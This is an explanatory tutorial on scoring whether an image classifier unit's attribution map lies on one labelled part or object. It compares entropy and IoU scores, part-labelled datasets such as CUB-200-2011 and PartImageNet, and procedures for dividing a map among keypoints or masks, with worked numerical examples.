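# Measuring whether a network unit's attribution map covers one object or part

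## What the measurement asks of a unit

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the name of a bird species. To produce the label, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers who study how such networks work inside want to know what particular numbers stand for. One common method is to overlay the photograph with a heat map showing which pixels a given number depends on.

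In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) trained a small add-on for each of the 200 species that a bird classifier recognized. Each add-on reduced one layer of the classifier from 4,096 numbers to five, whose weighted sum came very close to the classifier's own score for that species. In a photograph of a European goldfinch, two of the five numbers contributed most to the score. One had a heat map on the bird's golden feathers and added 63.1, and the other had a heat map on its red forehead and added 15.2. The training used no labels for feathers or foreheads; people supplied those names after looking at the heat maps.

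Heat maps are blurry, which makes them hard to judge by eye. A blob centred on a bird's beak may also cover the eye, the throat and some of the breast, and two people can easily disagree about whether it marks the beak or half the bird. If somebody has already labelled the beak, throat and breast in the same photograph, we can instead add up how much of the map lies on each labelled part, then find a score that distinguishes a map on one part from a map on many.

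### Units and their maps

A *unit* is one dimension of a network's internal representation, meaning one of the numbers that a layer computes for an image or for each position in it. The five numbers behind the goldfinch are units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues instead used the network's own channels, each of which is the output of one small filter that a convolutional network slides over the whole image. When they rotated a layer's coordinates, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, the layer remained just as good for classification, but its single units matched human concepts less well.

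Two other kinds of unit are common in recent work. A *prototype* is a learned reference vector that the network compares with each patch of an image. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands, and each dictionary entry is a unit.

An *attribution map* is the array of numbers that a heat map displays. Each number is how much one pixel or patch of an image contributes to a unit's activation, which is the unit's value for that image.

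One way to compute such a map is to start at the unit and work backwards. Excitation backpropagation, the method behind the goldfinch maps, comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It places a credit of 1 on the unit and passes that credit down through the layers towards the image. At each step a neuron's credit goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to activation times connection weight:

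share of input *j* = (activation of *j* × weight of *j*) ÷ (sum of the same product over all inputs with non-negative weights)

Inputs with negative weights get no credit, because they push the neuron's activation down. If a unit has three inputs with activations 3, 1 and 4 and weights 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2, the products for the two positive weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the inputs receive 75%, 25% and none of the credit. Each neuron lower down adds up the credit it receives from all the neurons above it, and the same rule splits the total again. Summing over the channels at each position in the chosen layer gives a grid of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which can be treated as a probability distribution over places in the image. Maps from higher layers are coarser, because neurons there respond to larger areas.

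An attribution map can still give credit to the wrong object. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, Zhang and colleagues found that the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To correct this, they made a contrastive map. They created a second, "non-elephant" output by reversing the sign of every weight in the elephant output, subtracted its map from the original, and set negative values to zero. Qi and colleagues used this contrastive version.

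The alternative is to read the map directly from the unit's activations. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and keep a separate vector of features for each patch. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) run a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on every patch. A unit's activations, laid out on the grid of patches, form its heat map. Zhou and colleagues had already read the maps of convolutional channels in much the same way, with a forward pass and no backpropagation. This method is quick, but the map only shows where a unit is active, and its activity at a patch may depend on pixels elsewhere in the image.

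### From a map to a number

Images are labeled with either keypoints or part masks. A *keypoint* marks a part with a single pixel, so it doesn't show the part's shape or size. The bird photographs that Qi and colleagues used have up to 15 keypoints each, including one for the beak and one for the tail. A *part mask* marks every pixel that belongs to a part or object. The *part share* is the fraction of the map's mass that lies on that part, calculated by adding up the map inside the mask and dividing by the map's total. Calculating it from keypoints requires first deciding how far each part extends.

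*Entropy* is a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is. For shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1, it is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

where a share of zero adds nothing. Take an image with only two labelled parts, beak and wing. If the whole map lies on the beak, the entropy is 0. A split of 90% and 10% gives 0.33, and an even split gives ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest value possible with two parts. More parts raise the ceiling. Qi and colleagues built their locality score on entropy, so in their results a lower number is better.

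*Intersection over union*, or IoU, compares two regions, so one first turns the map into a region, usually by keeping only the places where it exceeds some threshold. IoU is the area that this region and the part mask share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the unit's region has 30 pixels, the beak mask has 40, and they overlap in 20, together they cover 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 pixels and the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

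Entropy and IoU can rank the same units in opposite orders. A unit that responds only to the tip of the beak might have a map covering 10 of the 40 beak pixels and nothing else. Its entropy is 0, the best possible score, but its IoU with the beak is 10/40 = 0.25. That is worse than the 0.4 of the unit above, even though a third of that unit's region lay off the beak. So "covers one part" can mean staying inside the part or filling it, and the choice of score determines which meaning is used.

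### Why one part is worth having

The simplest reason to measure locality is that it helps in naming a unit. If a unit's map keeps to the beak, "beak" is a reasonable first guess at its name. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people understand features better in models whose features activate more locally. But units often cover more than one part. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes landing-gear features that at times also fire on the nearby engine or lower fuselage, and cabin-window features that include some of the surrounding aircraft body. None of the features chosen for close study kept cleanly to a single part in all of its strongest examples. A name like "the landing-gear feature" is therefore slightly inaccurate, and a locality score helps measure by how much.

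The other reason is to explain predictions. Qi and colleagues observe that people like explanations of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D", such as "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak". Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that an ordinary attribution map for the whole prediction shows where the important pixels are, but not which concept the model found there. A handful of units, each with its own map and its own contribution to the prediction, can show both. For a green-tailed towhee, the units listed included green feathers, with a contribution of 37.2, and a red crown, with 28.5.

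Such short lists have since become practical for much larger tasks. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 part concepts from a stock of 1,024, and illustrates a prediction with the four that matter most. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, a simple classifier using this description is right 83.2% of the time, against 83.4% with the underlying model's full features. But if every one of five maps in an explanation covers half the bird, a reader can't tell which parts of the bird led to the prediction.

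### Locality, consistency and faithfulness

For these scores, *locality* means that a unit's attribution map lies on one labelled part of an image and does not spread over several. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) uses the word differently, for models that predict named concepts such as "red fruit". It checks whether a concept's prediction stays the same when the pixels outside the concept's region change. This tests what the prediction depends on, so a prediction can fail even if its map lies on one part.

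*Consistency* requires a unit to mark the same part in every image. A unit that marks the beak in one photograph and the tail in the next is local in both but not consistent. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) shows a prototype that moves between parts like this. Qi and colleagues found a milder case with the downy woodpecker. Males have a red spot on the head, and one unit marked it. Females lack the spot, and on them the same unit marked stripes on the head and body. They guessed that the red spot is the feature that best identifies the species, and that training had put some other features into the same unit for the birds without it.

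Under some definitions, a unit can also pass when its map covers more than one part. Huang and colleagues draw a box of fixed size around the highest point of the map and note which keypoints fall inside. A unit whose map peaks on the beak in every photograph will pass that test, even if the rest of the map covers half the bird.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an interpretation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A map with a neat blob on a beak is very plausible, but it is faithful only if the unit's value comes from the beak.

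In a vision transformer, patches exchange information at every layer, so the vector at the beak can end up carrying information about the wing. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They averaged DINOv3's features over the patches of one bird part, then tried to predict the attributes of every part from them. Features from the right part predicted its attributes better than features from the wrong parts by only 0.019 in mean average precision, a measure of prediction quality that runs from 0 to 1. The gap would be somewhat small even without any exchange, because the colour of a bird's head helps predict the colour of its wings. To allow for this, they ran the model again with all exchange between parts blocked, and the gap grew to 0.070. On photographs of faces, where attributes such as wearing a hat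 and smiling are less related, it grew from 0.036 to 0.266. They tested averaged features rather than single units, but a unit read patch by patch would seem open to the same problem. Its map could cover exactly the beak in every photograph while its value depended a good deal on the wing.

Maps from backward methods have a different weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the maps from excitation backpropagation and several related methods hardly depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) reply in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that such maps show the input information used in a decision, and should therefore change little when the weights are random. That may well explain the behaviour, but a map that would look much the same for a different unit is still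 weak evidence about the unit being studied.

The model of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues makes a unit's map faithful by design, because the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the unit's activation. The model does not limit how large an area a unit may cover. One of its units, which contributes to the prediction "school bus", stands for the colour yellow. Such a unit need not be confined to one part of the bus, so its map can be spread out and still be correct.

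## Choosing images with labelled parts or objects

All of these scores require photographs with the parts or objects already marked. Marking them is slow and expensive, so most researchers use an existing dataset and accept its labels, which determine what counts as "one part". If a dataset has a single label for a bird's head, a map that covers the beak and both eyes lies on one part. The same map lies on three parts in CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset that Qi and colleagues used, because the beak and each eye have separate labels.

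### Birds with keypoints

CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) found the photographs through Flickr's image search and filtered them with the help of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The workers also drew a box around each bird, answered questions about its appearance, and clicked on the centre of each of 15 parts.

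Seven of the 15 parts lie on or next to the head: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat, left eye and right eye. The other eight are the back, belly, breast, tail, left wing, right wing, left leg and right leg.

The 15 keypoints are unevenly spaced. A slightly blurred map on the head can touch three or four labels, while a whole wing has just one. Left and right parts also have separate labels, so a unit that responds to legs covers two labels in any photograph that shows both legs. Aniraj and colleagues avoided this by merging the keypoints into seven regions: head, back, belly, breast, wing, leg and tail. The merged list works well for testing whether a unit responds to legs, but the full list is better for finer parts such as the crown. It's best to choose a list before computing any scores, because a map has fewer labels to spread across when the list is shorter.

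Five workers clicked on each photograph, and Wah and colleagues took the median of their positions for each part, which limits the effect of a single bad click. Suppose four workers place the beak at horizontal positions 210, 212, 214 and 215, and the fifth clicks on the wing by mistake, at 290. The median is 214, while the average is 228, which may be off the beak. According to the README in GitHub's *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, each part also has a flag that is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Hidden parts have the coordinates (0, 0), so a program that ignores the flag will put them in the top left corner of the photograph.

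A separate file contains each worker's clicks. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) used these instead of the median in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*. They drew a square 10 pixels wide around each worker's click on a visible part, so a part on which the workers disagreed got a larger, looser region.

The separate clicks also help in deciding how far to trust the labels. Wah and colleagues used the spread of the workers' clicks to measure the errors of a program that finds bird parts. The program was off by 2.47 standard deviations on average, compared with 1 for a typical worker. One could check a locality score similarly, by recomputing it with a single worker's clicks in place of the medians. A large change would mean that the score reflects the clicks more than the unit.

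Caltech warns on its CUB dataset page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, so an ImageNet network's training set may include photographs from CUB's test set. This overlap is probably less serious for locality than for accuracy, because ImageNet's class labels don't identify bird parts. Still, a unit's maps could be neater on photographs from the training set than on new ones.

### Rooms and everyday scenes with object masks

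Places365 has 1.8 million training photographs, each labelled only with one of 365 kinds of scene. For object labels, Qi and colleagues used ADE20K, which has about 28,000 images according to *PACO* (2023). ADE20K has masks for nearly everything in view, and one expert annotator drew most of them, which helps keep the object names consistent. Ten of the Places365 categories are rooms with enough object labels to be useful, including kitchens, bedrooms, offices and waiting rooms.

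Qi and colleagues count hundreds of object labels in ADE20K, and some are near-synonyms or refer to things that lie on top of one another. A made bed can have separate labels for the bed, blanket, comforter and cushion. A unit that responds to made beds would then seem to cover four objects, although most people would count a made bed as one.

ADE20K also has some part masks. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) lists 80 kinds of object with part labels in ADE20K, but *PACO* notes that ADE20K's part benchmark uses only 8 of them because the rest have too few labels. ADE20K is therefore much better for testing whether a unit's attribution map covers one object than whether it covers one part.

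COCO-Stuff covers a wider range of scenes, with about 164,000 everyday photographs. Its labels cover 80 kinds of countable object, such as dogs and cars, and 91 kinds of "stuff", such as grass and sky. Annotators outlined the objects by hand. For the stuff, they painted over small clusters of similar pixels that a program had grouped, which is faster but makes the borders depend on the grouping. COCO-Stuff has no part masks, so a unit's map covering only a dog's ear and one covering the whole dog would both fall inside "dog" and get a perfect entropy score.

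### Animals and vehicles with part masks

PartImageNet has masks for the parts themselves. He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *PartImageNet*, chose 158 classes from ImageNet, sorted them into 11 categories, and gave each category its own list of parts:

| Category | Part labels |
|---|---|
| Quadruped | head, body, foot, tail |
| Biped | head, body, hand, foot, tail |
| Fish | head, body, fin, tail |
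| Bird | head, body, wing, foot, tail |
| Snake | head, body |
| Reptile | head, body, foot, tail |
| Car | body, tire, side mirror |
| Bicycle | head, body, seat, tire |
| Boat | body, sail |
| Aeroplane | head, body, wing, engine, tail |
| Bottle | body, mouth |

The lists contain 40 labels in total but only 13 different names, because a fish's head and a bird's head count as two labels. This matters only when combining results across photographs, since He and colleagues removed every photograph with more than one suitable object. A unit that responds to the heads of all animals covers six labels, so anyone who averages its part shares over the whole dataset should merge the head labels first.

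The whole dataset has 24,095 photographs, and Pardyl and colleagues scored their units on the 1,206 in the validation set. About 22% of all the photographs have only one or two part masks, and 58% have three to six. If only one part has a mask, any map that stays on that part gets a perfect score. If the score also ignores unlabelled pixels, a map that spills onto the background gets a perfect score too. So it is worth counting the masks in each photograph before scoring it.

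To keep the masks consistent, He and colleagues gave each category its own group of annotators, who first took lessons and did a test round. Inspectors checked a random sample of their work, and examiners then reviewed most of the images and sent back the bad ones. Annotators had to mark every visible part, however small, and leave out anything in front of the object. To keep the lists of parts short, they counted horns as part of the head.

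An animal's neck has no visible line separating the head from the body. He and colleagues write that no set of rules could keep all annotators consistent about this border, because the animals' poses vary so much. They let the annotators within a group talk to each other, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. A unit centred on the neck will get a poor locality score wherever the annotators drew the border.

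Very small parts also make locality hard to measure. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) judged the side mirrors of PartImageNet's cars too tiny for segmentation, the task of finding a part's exact outline. The main model of Pardyl and colleagues divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A mirror narrower than 14 pixels will usually share its patch with the car's body, so even a perfect mirror detector's map would cover both.

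Pascal-Part is an older and smaller dataset of the same type, with about 10,000 photographs of 20 kinds of object. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) used it for an entropy score much like that of Qi and colleagues. They needed classes that also appear in another dataset, which left 12 of the 20. Four of those (boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas) had no usable part labels. The remaining eight were aeroplanes, bicycles, bottles, buses, cars, motorbikes, trains and TV monitors. Each had between 272 (bottles) and 616 (cars) usable photographs.

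Newer datasets cover more kinds of object. PACO has part masks for 75 kinds of common object, and about ten times as many individual objects with part masks as PartImageNet. PartImageNet++ extends part masks to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 photographs each. Researchers can use these masks to test units that respond to parts of tools or furniture, for example, but 100 photographs per class may be too few if a unit is active in only a handful of them.

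### Broden and FunnyBirds

Some units respond to a colour or a texture rather than a part. The Broden collection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues used in their work on Network Dissection, has labels for both, as well as for scenes, objects, parts and materials. It combines ADE20K and Pascal-Part with three other datasets and has about 63,000 images. Annotators of the original datasets made most of the masks, and a program assigned each pixel one of 11 colour names. Broden's labels merge synonyms and omit distinctions such as left and right, so it avoids some of the problems of CUB and ADE20K.

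A unit for the colour yellow, like the one Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found contributing to "school bus", would score badly on part masks but could match a colour label in Broden. But Broden's labels overlap. One pixel can be yellow, metal, part of a door and part of a bus at once, so the shares of a map can add up to more than 1, and their entropy would then mean very little. Broden is better suited to IoU, which compares a unit with one label at a time. Broden's scene and texture labels describe whole images, so they can't help locate anything.

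FunnyBirds is a dataset of computer-generated birds. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, describe it as 50 classes built from 26 different parts, such as particular beaks and tails. They used it to develop a method for splitting prototypes that mix several parts. The program that draws each bird also labels the pixels of each part, so the masks are exact and nobody has to mark the boundaries by hand. These masks let them check automatically whether a prototype was mixed, without a user study for each version of the method.

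This makes FunnyBirds useful for testing a score before using it on photographs. If a unit's map is known to lie on the beak but the score is poor, the labels can't be the cause. However, the birds are much simpler than real ones, so a network trained on them may develop units whose maps cover single parts more cleanly than those of a network trained on photographs. Good scores on FunnyBirds are therefore some evidence that the method works, but very little about units in other networks.

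### Keypoints compared with masks

The main advantage of keypoints is that they take less work to label. A keypoint takes one click, while a mask requires tracing the whole outline. He and colleagues describe keypoints and boxes as relatively easy to make and part masks as much harder, especially for animals, which bend and partly hide their own bodies. This is probably why CUB could use five workers per photograph.

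Keypoints don't show how far a part extends. A typical CUB photograph has about 250,000 pixels, and at most 15 of them have a part label, so part shares depend heavily on the rule for assigning the rest, such as giving each pixel to the nearest keypoint. IoU depends even more directly on a part's shape, so with keypoints alone it would mostly measure how well the unit's map matches the regions produced by that rule.

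Masks avoid this, but their borders can look more exact than they are, because there is often no true border between parts. In PartImageNet, the line between a dog's head and body is partly one annotator's decision. With keypoints, the researcher makes that decision, but applies the same rule to every photograph.

The two kinds of label also differ for hidden parts. In CUB, a hidden part still has an entry in the file, with a flag showing that it should be left out. In PartImageNet, a hidden part has no mask, so you can't tell from the masks alone whether a bird's feet are behind a branch or an annotator forgot to label them.

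Part labels and object labels both leave some pixels unlabelled. Part masks may miss areas inside the object as well as the whole background. Pham and colleagues note that part annotation is often incomplete, so for one of their other scores they used the object's bounding box alongside the part masks. If much of a unit's map falls on unlabelled pixels, low entropy over the rest is weak evidence that the map covers one object or part.

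Any change to an image's size or framing must also be applied to its labels. Many networks take a square input, and a common way to make one is to cut out the centre of the photograph, which can remove a bird's tail. For their part scores, Pardyl and colleagues instead resized each whole photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and moved the masks and keypoints to match. This keeps every labelled part in the picture but slightly distorts its shape.

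### Matching the dataset to the question

Part labels also exist in a few more specialized areas. Aniraj and colleagues used CelebA, which has 202,599 face photographs, each with five keypoints: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. They also used CheXlocalize, in which radiologists outlined signs of disease on the 234 validation and 668 test images of a larger chest X-ray collection. The outlines mark signs such as fluid around the lungs, not body parts, so they are suited to testing whether a unit has found the diseased area.

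| Question about a unit | Dataset | Labels | Scores it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover one part of a bird? | CUB-200-2011 | 15 keypoints with visibility flags | Purity; entropy, after a rule has turned the keypoints into regions |
| Does it cover one object in a room? | ADE20K with Places categories | Object masks, hundreds of labels | Entropy, IoU |
| Does it cover one object or material in an everyday scene? | COCO-Stuff | Masks for 80 objects and 91 kinds of stuff | Entropy, IoU |
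| Does it cover the same part in many kinds of animal or vehicle? | PartImageNet | Masks with 40 part labels | Entropy, IoU, purity, consistency |
| Does it cover one part of a vehicle or other rigid object? | Pascal-Part | Part masks, missing for some classes | Entropy, IoU |
| Does it respond to a colour or material instead of a part? | Broden | Overlapping masks of several types | IoU |
| Does the score itself work when the labels are exact? | FunnyBirds | Computer-generated part masks | Entropy, IoU, purity, consistency |
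| Does it cover one part of a face? | CelebA | 5 keypoints | Purity; entropy, after a rule has turned the keypoints into regions |
| Does it cover the diseased area in a chest X-ray? | CheXlocalize | Masks by radiologists | IoU |

Many popular datasets have no part labels. Of the seven that Pardyl and colleagues used, only PartImageNet and CUB have them. On the other five (ImageNet, Places365, Stanford Cars, Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers), they could measure how well their units supported classification but not whether a unit covered one part.

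If a dataset has no part labels, researchers can use a similar dataset that does. PartImageNet includes dogs and cars, and He and colleagues mention two more datasets, CarFusion and ApolloCar3D, that have keypoints on cars. But a unit that helps to tell two models of car apart may hardly respond to the cars in another dataset, which leaves no map to score. Researchers can also ask people to judge the maps. Pardyl and colleagues had 120 participants rate how consistently units from CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet marked the same part, and Michalski and colleagues ran a user study on birds, cars and pets. These ratings don't require part labels, but researchers have to run a new round with participants for each new set of units.

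## Dividing the map among the labelled parts

Given a labelled photograph and a unit's attribution map, the next step is to calculate how much of the map belongs to each part. This takes a few lines of code with part masks, but keypoints need a longer procedure.

### Preparing the map

Shares can't be negative, but many maps contain negative numbers. If a map has +3 on the beak and −1 on the wing, dividing by the total of 2 gives the beak a share of 1.5 and the wing a share of −0.5, and you can't compute an entropy from those. Setting negative values to zero first gives shares of 100% and 0%, while taking absolute values gives 75% and 25%.

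Pham and colleagues count only positive attributions, while *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values to measure how much of a map lies in the correct region, because it aims to test the map's location and not the sign of each pixel's effect. Positive values show what raises a unit's activation, and absolute values also include what lowers it. People usually name a unit after the things that activate it, so dropping the negative values seems the better default. However, a "beak" unit that also depends on the absence of something at the wing will then look like a pure beak unit.

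Keeping the signs of attribution values also causes problems for simpler scores. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) uses a ratio that compares the attribution outside an object's mask with the attribution inside it. The ratio diverged for some maps because they had no positive values inside the mask, so the paper first makes every value positive.

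After this step, divide the map by its total so that it sums to 1. The contrastive maps that Qi and colleagues used need this even though they come from a probabilistic method. The map for "elephant" and the map for "non-elephant" each sum to 1, so their difference sums to 0, and the positive part of that difference usually sums to less than 1. If the two maps are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), only 0.3 on the first pixel remains, which becomes 1 after the division. Zhang and colleagues note that something positive always remains unless the two maps are identical. But when the remainder is tiny, the division can make a faint difference look like a strong map.

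Dividing each map by its own total also gives every photograph equal weight in the final average, so a photograph can't dominate just because its map has large values. This is usually what you want, but it means a photograph the unit barely responds to counts as much as one it responds to strongly.

### Lining up the map with the labels

The map is often a coarse grid, such as 16 by 16 patches, while the labels refer to pixels of the original photograph, so both must be put on the same grid before any summing. Pardyl and colleagues resized each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and resized the masks by giving each new pixel the label of the nearest old one. The more usual method, averaging neighbouring pixels, would produce wrong labels. If 3 stands for "head" and 5 for "tail", their average is 4, which may stand for "foot". For keypoints, they scaled the coordinates, so a beak at (250, 150)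 in a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high moves to (112, 89.6).

One can then either enlarge the map to the size of the photograph or shrink the masks to the size of the map. Enlarging smooths the map, which pushes some of its mass across the borders of parts. Shrinking means choosing one label per patch, and for some of their scores Pardyl and colleagues did this by majority vote among the pixels in each grid cell. A bird's foot that never fills most of a cell then disappears from the labels. Resizing can change the map's total as well, so it's safest to normalise it again afterwards. (How far resolution and cropping can move a score comes up later.)

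### Adding up the mass inside masks

With masks, a part's share of the map is the sum of the attribution inside its mask. Qi and colleagues handled objects in rooms this way. The only real decision is how to treat attribution that falls outside every mask.

Suppose 40% of a map lies on the beak and the other 60% on unlabelled background:

- Qi and colleagues divide the object shares by their sum before computing entropy. Applied here, this drops the background and gives the beak a share of 100%, so the map gets a perfect score.
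- Wittenmayer and colleagues treat the background as one more label. The shares are 40% and 60%, and the map gets a poor score.
- Pham and colleagues count the background in the total but give it no label, so the beak has 40% and the other 60% belongs to nothing.

Under the last option, a map that lies entirely on the background has a share of zero for every part, so its entropy is 0, the best possible value. If we add a background label, the entropy is still 0 because that label has a share of 100%, but anyone who looks at the shares can see that the map covers only background.

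Overlapping masks cause the opposite problem, because mass in the overlap counts twice. Pham and colleagues merge overlapping masks into one region when they measure how much of a map falls on any part. Merging works for that total, but computing each part's share requires assigning each shared pixel to one part or splitting it among the overlapping parts.

### Why one pixel is not enough

If a part is labelled with a keypoint, the map can be read at that pixel. Qi and colleagues tried this on CUB and got reasonable numbers for small parts such as the beak, but not for large parts such as the wing. The wing's keypoint is in the middle of the wing, while their units responded mainly to its edges, so a map could lie almost entirely on the wing and still be close to zero at the keypoint.

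So they gave every keypoint a region using a *Voronoi partition*, which assigns each pixel inside the bird's bounding box to the nearest keypoint. They preferred this to outlining the parts with a segmentation program because they had no correct outlines to work from and did not want to add the program's errors to the score. Some of their maps also spilled slightly over the edge of the bird, and they wanted that mass to count towards the nearest part.

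The partition by itself created a new problem. Wings and tails have large regions, so they always got much higher scores than beaks and eyes, and the regions also took in a lot of background far from any keypoint. To correct for this, Qi and colleagues gave less weight to pixels further from the keypoint. The full procedure for one unit and one photograph is:

1. Assign each pixel in the bounding box to its nearest keypoint.
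2. Compute the straight-line distance *d* from each pixel to that keypoint.
3. Rescale the distances so that they run from 0 to 1.
4. Give each pixel a weight of 1 minus its rescaled distance. For every other part, the pixel's weight is 0.
5. For each part, multiply the map by the weights and add up the results.
6. Add up the mass outside the bounding box and assign it to a 16th label, *context*.

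Qi and colleagues added the context label because mass outside the box suggests that the unit uses the bird's surroundings, such as water or branches, rather than the bird. This is plausible when the mass is far from the bird. But a tight box ends at the bird's extremities, so a blurry map centred on the tip of the beak can easily extend past the box and count as context. Sky inside the box, such as under a raised wing, also counts as part of the bird.

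### A six-pixel example

If a bounding box is a single row of six pixels, with the beak's keypoint at pixel 1 and the wing's at pixel 6, the largest distance from any pixel to its nearest keypoint is 2. Dividing the distances by 2 rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nearest keypoint | beak | beak | beak | wing | wing | wing |
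| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Map × weight | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Without the weights, the beak's share is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.80 and the wing's is 0.20. With the weights, the beak has 0.55 and the wing 0.05. These add up to only 0.60 because the weights have removed 40% of the map. Dividing both by 0.60 gives 0.917 for the beak and 0.083 for the wing. Reading the map only at the two keypoints would have given 0.4 for the beak and 0 for the wing, missing the wing's share.

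In this case the weights make the map look more local because they remove mass near the border between the two regions, where it's least clear which part a pixel belongs to. They don't always help, though. If the map had 0.8 on pixel 3 and 0.2 on pixel 6, the unweighted shares would again be 0.80 for the beak and 0.20 for the wing. But the weight at pixel 3 is 0, so all the mass left after weighting would be on the wing. The weights can therefore change which part a unit seems to cover, as well as how local it looks.

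The weights also bring back some of the trouble with single pixels. Qi and colleagues moved away from single pixels because their units responded to the edges of wings, but the weights are lowest at edges. They report that, in an example photograph, the new method gave some units visibly higher values for the wing and tail than the single-pixel method did. That is an improvement, but one photograph isn't enough to show that the method balances large and small parts correctly.

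### What the 2017 paper leaves open

The paper says that the distances are rescaled to between 0 and 1 but doesn't state the divisor. It could be the largest distance within each part's own region, or a single number for the whole photograph, such as the size of the bounding box. In the six-pixel example, dividing by 5, the distance between the two keypoints, gives weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 on each side. The shares are then 0.70 and 0.14, or 0.833 and 0.167 after renormalising. The beak's share of the same map can therefore range from 80% to 92%, depending on whether a weight is used and what its divisor is.

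A single divisor seems to fit the stated aim of balancing large and small parts better than a separate one for each region. On a perfectly even map, a circular region with four times the radius of another has 16 times the area, so without weights it gets 16 times the share. If each keypoint is at the centre of its circle, the average distance to it from points in the circle is two-thirds of the radius. With each circle's own radius as its divisor, the average weight is therefore 1/3 in both, and the ratio is still 16 to 1. If both use the larger radius, the average weight is 1/3 in the large circle and 5/6 in the small one, and the ratio drops to 6.4 to 1. Separate divisors would still reduce the influence of distant background, but they would not reduce the advantage of large parts on an even map.

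The paper also does not specify whether context mass is discounted. Context has no keypoint from which to measure distance, so the simplest reading is that it counts in full. Suppose 20% of a map lies outside the box and the other 80% has the same pattern as in the six-pixel example. After weighting, the beak has 0.44, the wing 0.04 and context 0.20. Renormalising gives 0.65, 0.06 and 0.29, so context's share grows from 20% to 29% only because the bird's own mass was discounted. Units with any spill outside the box would therefore look less local than they are.

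The paper also doesn't explain how to treat hidden parts, as it describes 15 regions for each photograph. If a program kept CUB's placeholder coordinates for hidden parts, it could assign some pixels towards the top left of the box to a part that isn't visible.

Anyone writing a new implementation has to settle these three points and should report how they did so. All three concern the 2017 paper, and Qi and colleagues published a later version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

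A simpler rule would be to draw a square of fixed size around each keypoint, as Sylvain and colleagues did, and leave everything else unlabelled. This needs no distance weight, but a square small enough for an eye covers very little of a wing. Some purity scores use a fixed window around the map's peak instead of a square around each keypoint.

### How much of the map to keep

Qi and colleagues kept all of a map's positive mass when computing shares. This needs no extra setting and is the safest choice when the faint areas mean something, but faint values can add up. Suppose a map of 224 by 224 pixels has a blob of 1,000 pixels at a value of 1 and a haze at 0.01 everywhere else. The haze is almost invisible in a picture, yet it covers 49,176 pixels and holds about a third of the total mass.

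Pardyl and colleagues remove the faintest areas with a *90% mass cutoff*. They add up the pixels from strongest to weakest until they reach 90% of the total, then keep every pixel at least as strong as the last one added, so tied pixels are kept or dropped together. In the six-pixel map, pixels 1 and 2 hold 0.7, and two of the three pixels at 0.1 bring the total to 0.9. Without the rule for ties, the program would drop one of the three more or less arbitrarily. Dropping pixel 3 would give the beak 78% of what's left, and dropping pixel 5 would give it 89%. With the rule, all three stay and the beak's share remains 80%.

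The cutoff works well against a thin haze but not against a thick one. With the haze at 0.001, it holds less than 5% of the mass, so the blob alone passes 90% and the program removes the haze. With the haze at 0.01, the blob holds only 67%, so the program has to include some of the haze to reach 90%. It then keeps all of the haze, because all of it has the same value.

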